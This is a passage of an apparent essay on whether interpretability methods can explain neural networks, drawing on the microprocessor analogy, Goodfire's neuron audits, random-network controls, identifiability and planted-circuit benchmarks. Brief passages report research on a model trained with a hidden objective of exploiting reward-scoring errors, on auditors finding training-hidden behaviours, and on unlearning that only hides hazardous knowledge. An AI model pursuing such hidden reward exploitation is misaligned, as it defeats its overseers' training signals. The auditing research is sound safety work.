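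He then trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons forced unrelated features together, these versions should have been full of arbitrary mixtures. Because superposition does not readily predict this result, it is stronger evidence than the 99–100% figure, which depends on what someone counts as easy to interpret.

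Studies of other parts of these older networks give less support to interpreting single neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found curve detectors that nobody could see by examining individual neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than ones based on principal components, the combinations of neurons along which activity varies most. Cammarata could attribute the AlexNet result to an old architecture. The curve detectors are harder for him to explain, because they come from early layers and his explanation concerns the late ones.

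### Goodfire's evidence from language models

Cammarata makes similar claims about language models. In preliminary audits of one called Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activity. In many current models the activity is

a(x) = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

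where g and u are learned lists of weights and SiLU is a smooth function that mostly suppresses negative values. The second factor can be positive or negative, so a neuron can push in either of two opposite directions.

In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He attributes the change since then to better tools and newer models, and he admits that the percentages depend on where one sets the thresholds. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that counts as one job is partly a matter of taste. He thinks most such mixtures arise because neurons grow offshoots during training. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

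The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, reports more systematic tests. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. They silenced the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations each time the model ran. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

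They next traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's stronger activity, token by token, well enough to undo 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron.

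The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, since even a vague description such as "ships" would separate passages about the Titanic from most random text. Text written using the descriptions is more convincing evidence, because it activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This resembles feature visualisation because it tests what causes the neuron to fire.

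The 95% and 73% figures do not by themselves show that neurons are easier to describe than arbitrary mixtures of neurons, because they are not comparisons with random directions. Tigges and colleagues do include random directions as baselines for their analysis of modes. Such comparisons are especially important because interpretability methods can give plausible explanations even of random networks, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) notes.

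Researchers outside Goodfire have found some support for the general idea. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and they used neurons to trace circuits. Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still respond to more than one kind of input. The "John" neuron, for example, fires in two unrelated contexts but makes the same contribution in both.

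### The critics

Cammarata's essay drew objections almost at once. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that made none of the problems easier. Jacob Hilton, now at the Alignment Research Center, objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture, since by his estimate researchers can explain less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture significantly. Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far, that he was not reporting a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question.

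Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI and Goodfire discussed an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

Potts's complaint about a hunch is somewhat weaker now, because the companion paper came out three weeks later with measurements, but Hilton's is as strong as before. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, since someone can know the main function of most neurons and still understand very little of what they do together.

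*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested the sparsity result in more detail by measuring how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of dense models (those without experts), though in one of them it rose only 1.4-fold.

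Goodfire's figure of 7.8% excludes one expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. With that expert included, inneratom-ai calculates that their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens among the experts. That may not apply to the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

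*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a further worry about the texts used for testing. It argues that the point of interpretability is to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so an explanation should reveal more than reading the prompt would. It suggests tests such as gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Learning patterns from the prompt seems the most important test for the comparison with a chip, because a language model behaves most like a general-purpose machine when it does this.

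### Would a label for every neuron be enough?

Every transistor in the 6502 is easy to label, because each is a switch and the wiring diagram shows what turns it on and what it drives. Jonas and Kording had all this information and still needed the textbook account to explain the chip. By their standard, describing single neurons can't be enough to explain a network either.

Neuron labels are more informative than transistor labels, because "responds to the Titanic" refers to what the text is about, while "switch" refers to nothing in Donkey Kong. But an explanation also has to cover how the neurons work together, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 80 times as many neurons for a single token as the 6502 has transistors. Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually keeps recalling a fact correctly until someone alters many of its neurons. Most of those neurons represent something related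 to the fact, so they can be interpreted individually even though the fact is spread across many of them.

One standard Jonas and Kording considered was a description exact enough for a synthetic part to replace the original. Tigges and colleagues attempt this for single neurons in their simulation test, and they succeed to a fair degree. Replacing thousands of neurons at once would be much harder, since small errors could add up. Olah's 2021 essay cites a more ambitious case, in which Cammarata and colleagues rewrote a large chunk of a network from scratch and spliced it into a model. That seems to meet the standard for one part of one network, and it required an account of how neurons combine.

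Lazebnik's standard, the ability to repair a broken specimen, may be easier to approach with a trained network than with a chip. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to steer models about as well as trained methods do, and to help an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in a model. Neurons also helped show that most of the tested "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, appear only to hide it. Neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

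*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* predicts this kind of partial success. In its view, neuroscientists can find internal variables that track the world, and can sometimes steer behaviour by changing them, but they cannot explain a language model as clearly as people can explain how turning a key starts an engine. The paper concedes that people understand microprocessors much better than language models. It claims only that someone who knew nothing about either system, and had to learn by observing and experimenting on it, would find more in the language model than in the microprocessor.

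## Whether interpretability methods pass tests with known answers

Jonas and Kording wanted neuroscientists to try their methods on a system they already understood before trusting them on a brain. Lindsay took up this demand in 2022. She cites the chip study, along with Lazebnik's radio, as a reason to worry about the field's methods, but she prefers to test them on trained artificial networks rather than a simulated chip because such networks have more in common with brains. The networks' units add up weighted inputs from many other units, for example, and networks trained to recognise objects can predict activity in the visual cortex of primates.

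In Lindsay's procedure, a researcher first applies a tool to a network to get a hypothesis about how it works, then runs an experiment that could refute the hypothesis. She grades the outcome on four levels. At the lowest, no one can interpret the tool's output. At the second, the output gives some intuition but does not suggest an experiment. At the third, it suggests an experiment, and at the fourth, the experiment confirms the hypothesis.

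Lindsay's example is a network that recognises handwritten digits in images with different kinds of noise. The tool, called demixed PCA, tries to separate the network's activity into patterns that depend on the digit and patterns that depend on the noise. If it succeeds, a researcher might naturally hypothesise that the noise patterns don't help the network recognise digits, then remove them and see whether its accuracy improves. If accuracy doesn't improve, the tool has produced only a plausible explanation. She wants researchers to choose the tools and networks in advance and publish every result, including the failures.

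By this standard, the chip study's finding of "Donkey Kong transistors" would reach the third level, because it gives researchers a reason to try more games, but it would probably fail at the fourth.

Lindsay disagrees with Jonas and Kording about whether the tester should know the answer. She thinks people who know it may credit a tool with a discovery that they partly made themselves. Systems chosen because people understand them may also favour tools that find simple, familiar mechanisms. The chip study partly supports her, since Jonas and Kording needed a list of known signals to recognise the clock. But it also shows why knowing the answer is useful, because without the circuit diagram, someone would have had to devise an experiment for each Granger-causality arrow to find the false ones.

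### Untrained networks as a control

A network with random weights is an easy test to create. It has learned nothing, so any method that seems to reveal what it has learned must be misleading. Méloux and colleagues call such results "dead salmons", after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to their emotional content. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

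That correction was enough to deal with the salmon, but random networks can fool a method even when chance is not the problem. Méloux and colleagues therefore propose running the same analysis on the trained network and on B copies with random weights, and calculating

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

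They tried this with probes, using 100 random copies each time. The first probes used the activity of BERT, an early language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. These probes did much better than guessing on every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random copies at any layer. The gap grew in later layers, so this does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. For identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies.

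A third set of probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small model called Pythia-160m. The model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it starts with for each word, already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. After the embeddings passed through randomised layers, the figure was still about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network.

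Layers with random weights scramble their input but keep much of its information, which a probe can learn to recover. A probe that does better than guessing therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the network computed it or uses it. Similarly, Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity varied with brightness, but this did not show that the transistors computed or used brightness.

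Sparse autoencoders can also produce convincing results from random networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described each feature from examples of text that activated it, then used the description to judge which words in other examples activated it. The scores for trained and random networks were similar in many settings, especially with the larger models. A control that gave each word new random numbers each time it appeared scored close to chance.

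The features themselves were less alike. Those from random networks mostly responded to one or a few words, while those from trained networks became less tied to single words in later layers. One feature in an untrained network fired on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Such a feature can score well because it is easy to describe, but it comes from the spelling of the input. Heap and colleagues conclude that the average scores are inadequate. They explicitly do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

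In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. One version fixed the directions that represent features at random values, and another let them move only a limited distance from their random starting values. A third fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when used as probes, and 0.73 against 0.72 when used to edit the model's behaviour.

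This result counts against the scores, but the second version, which matched full training on interpretability, was not fully random. Its directions could change during training as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. For example, adding 0.8 times a unit-length starting direction to 0.6 times a real unit-length feature at right angles to it gives a direction that meets this limit, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That direction has a similarity of 0.6 with the real feature, far more than two random directions would typically have in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some of these autoencoders could therefore have learned a good deal.

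Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which behaviour and inputs the explanation covers, report how much it varies with the data and settings, and compare it with suitable controls. The controls could be fully randomised networks, networks with one randomised block, or networks whose training stopped early. The random directions in Goodfire's analysis of neurons serve a similar purpose. Méloux and colleagues admit that beating a random network is a weak test. A method can pass it and still choose the wrong explanation of a trained network.

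### When several explanations fit

The underlying problem is identifiability, meaning whether the evidence singles out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

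The researchers first ran every possible circuit in this network with everything else removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they looked for ways to interpret its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, so that every gate's output was consistent with its inputs. They found 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for units that might carry out their steps. There are many ways to compute XOR. For example, "at least one input is on, but not both" and "the first is on without the second, or the second without the first" always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps. The researchers tested each candidate with interchange interventions. They ran the network on one input, replaced some of its internal values with those from another input, and checked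 whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and the researchers found 159 ways to map them onto the network.

Interchange interventions are a demanding form of the experiment Lindsay recommends. Both algorithms would presumably get the top grade on her scale. A confirmed prediction rules out only rival explanations that predicted a different result.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when they trained a network on several logic functions at once, at least for up to four functions. Large language models are far bigger than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so it is hard to extrapolate. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers. The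 researchers accept that the problem may not carry over to large models, but think that anyone who expects it to disappear should show why.

A simpler example in the dead salmon paper shows how better experiments can help. Suppose a system copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Removing either unit alone doesn't change the output, so lesioning one part at a time, as Jonas and Kording did, would make both look dispensable. Tests of whole circuits have a different problem, because A alone, B alone and the two together all reproduce the behaviour. Preferring the simplest explanation rules out the pair but leaves a tie between A and B.

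Forcing A to 1 while X is 0 makes the system output 1, but an explanation that includes only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the explanation that includes only A, leaving only the one that includes both units. Méloux and colleagues point out that this was easy because they knew which interventions to try. In a large network, backup pathways may operate only in some contexts, and finding the right interventions is an open problem.

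### Networks with a planted answer

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by deciding in advance how a network will work. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that converts a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. One program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, one layer marks each "x" with a 1, and the next averages the marks up to each position. Researchers can test an interpretability method by comparing its explanation of the network with the original program.

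Testing methods on compiled networks is close to what Jonas and Kording asked for, and these networks are much more like a language model than the 6502 is. But they are tidier than trained networks. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own separate space, so they contain no superposition unless someone compresses them afterwards.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) made the networks more realistic by training them. They assigned each step of a known program to particular parts of a new network, then trained it using interchange interventions, penalising it if those parts did not behave like the program's steps or if any other part affected the answer. The resulting 86 networks have weights distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks. Most carry out small algorithmic tasks, and one is based on a circuit proposed for GPT-2.

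Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to find the ones that matter, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). If one score were picked at random from each method, ACDC's would be higher about 74% of the time. In an earlier comparison, based partly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, the two had differed little. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, did poorly, but an improved version did not differ significantly from ACDC.

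Planting a known circuit in a network doesn't guarantee that the network uses only that circuit. When the researchers set parts of the networks to zero instead of swapping in values from other inputs, some parts outside the planted circuit turned out to matter. They suggest that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct, though many researchers consider setting parts to zero unreliable.

Gupta and colleagues describe the benchmark as a worst case, reasoning that a method that fails on such small networks will not give faithful results on the largest models. Jonas and Kording argued similarly from chips to brains, and both arguments are weak because a method may fail on the test system for reasons specific to that system. The special training left the benchmark networks with very small gradients, which may be why some gradient-based methods did badly, and those methods could do better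 on an ordinary model. Success on the benchmark would not guarantee success on a language model either, because each benchmark network has only one task and a language model has a huge number.

The benchmark has too few features to test sparse autoencoders, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data. They combined 3,200 known features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. In a version where some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, mostly the common ones.

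The rarest features appeared only about once in 300,000 samples, so it is understandable that the autoencoders missed them. Their failures are harder to excuse when all the features were equally common, because one type of autoencoder then recovered 99.9% of them, which shows that the data contained enough information. The other three types recovered almost none. Those three still accounted for about 67% of the variation, which many researchers would have taken as a reasonably good sign. The data was also built on the assumption that superposition is real, so it had the kind of structure that autoencoders are supposed to find.

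In 2025, Anthropic ran a planted-answer test on a full-sized language model. Its researchers trained the model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting known errors in the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and search its training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. This is the most realistic of these tests, but its result is weaker evidence about interpretability than it appears, because the training data contained strong clues and the teams only had to identify the objective, not explain how the model computes anything.

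### What should count as an explanation

In response, some researchers have tried to define more carefully what an explanation should look like. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024), which has Lindsay as one of its senior authors, proposes matching each tool to one of Marr's levels. Its main example is deception. At the level of the problem, researchers would ask what counts as lying for an AI system and what leads it to lie. At the level of the algorithm, they would ask how the model represents the truth and an intention to deceive, and how it combines them. At the physical level, they would look for the parts of the model that do this.

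He and colleagues think most interpretability research has focused on the physical level and neglected the first level, which may be the most important. They argue that each level limits what is possible at the others. Jonas and Kording used a chip to show that a wiring diagram is not an explanation. He and colleagues make the same point with the worm *C. elegans*, whose complete wiring did not explain its behaviour.

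Their framework should help researchers avoid presenting an answer at one level as an answer at another, such as treating a list of important units as an algorithm. But it doesn't solve the identifiability problem. In the XOR experiment, the researchers knew exactly what problem the network solved, and tens of thousands of explanations still fitted at the lower levels.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set stricter conditions. An explanation must be about the model itself rather than the software around it, refer to things that exist in the model, trace a continuous chain of causes, and be falsifiable. Both its predicted output and its intermediate steps have to match the model's.

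They adopt a similarly strict test for when activity represents something. The activity must carry information about it, the model must use that information, and inserting the information where it does not belong must be able to make the model err. The activity that probes read in random networks can meet the first condition, and so can the activity of the chip's brightness-tuned transistors.

The chip study plays only a small part in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument. They compare someone who knows every weight in a network with a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell, and cite Jonas and Kording in a footnote, apparently to warn that such knowledge may not be enough.

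They also argue that a model has a single ideal explanation, contained in its internal computations. Méloux and colleagues reply that even if such an explanation exists, it may not help researchers, who need evidence to identify it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have proposed criteria such as simplicity for choosing between explanations, but the example with units A and B shows that competing explanations can meet these criteria equally well.

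Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that their programme depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It holds that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise beyond their training data. Lillicrap and Kording suspected nearly the opposite. The XOR experiment cannot settle this disagreement, because its competing explanations were all simple enough for a person to understand.
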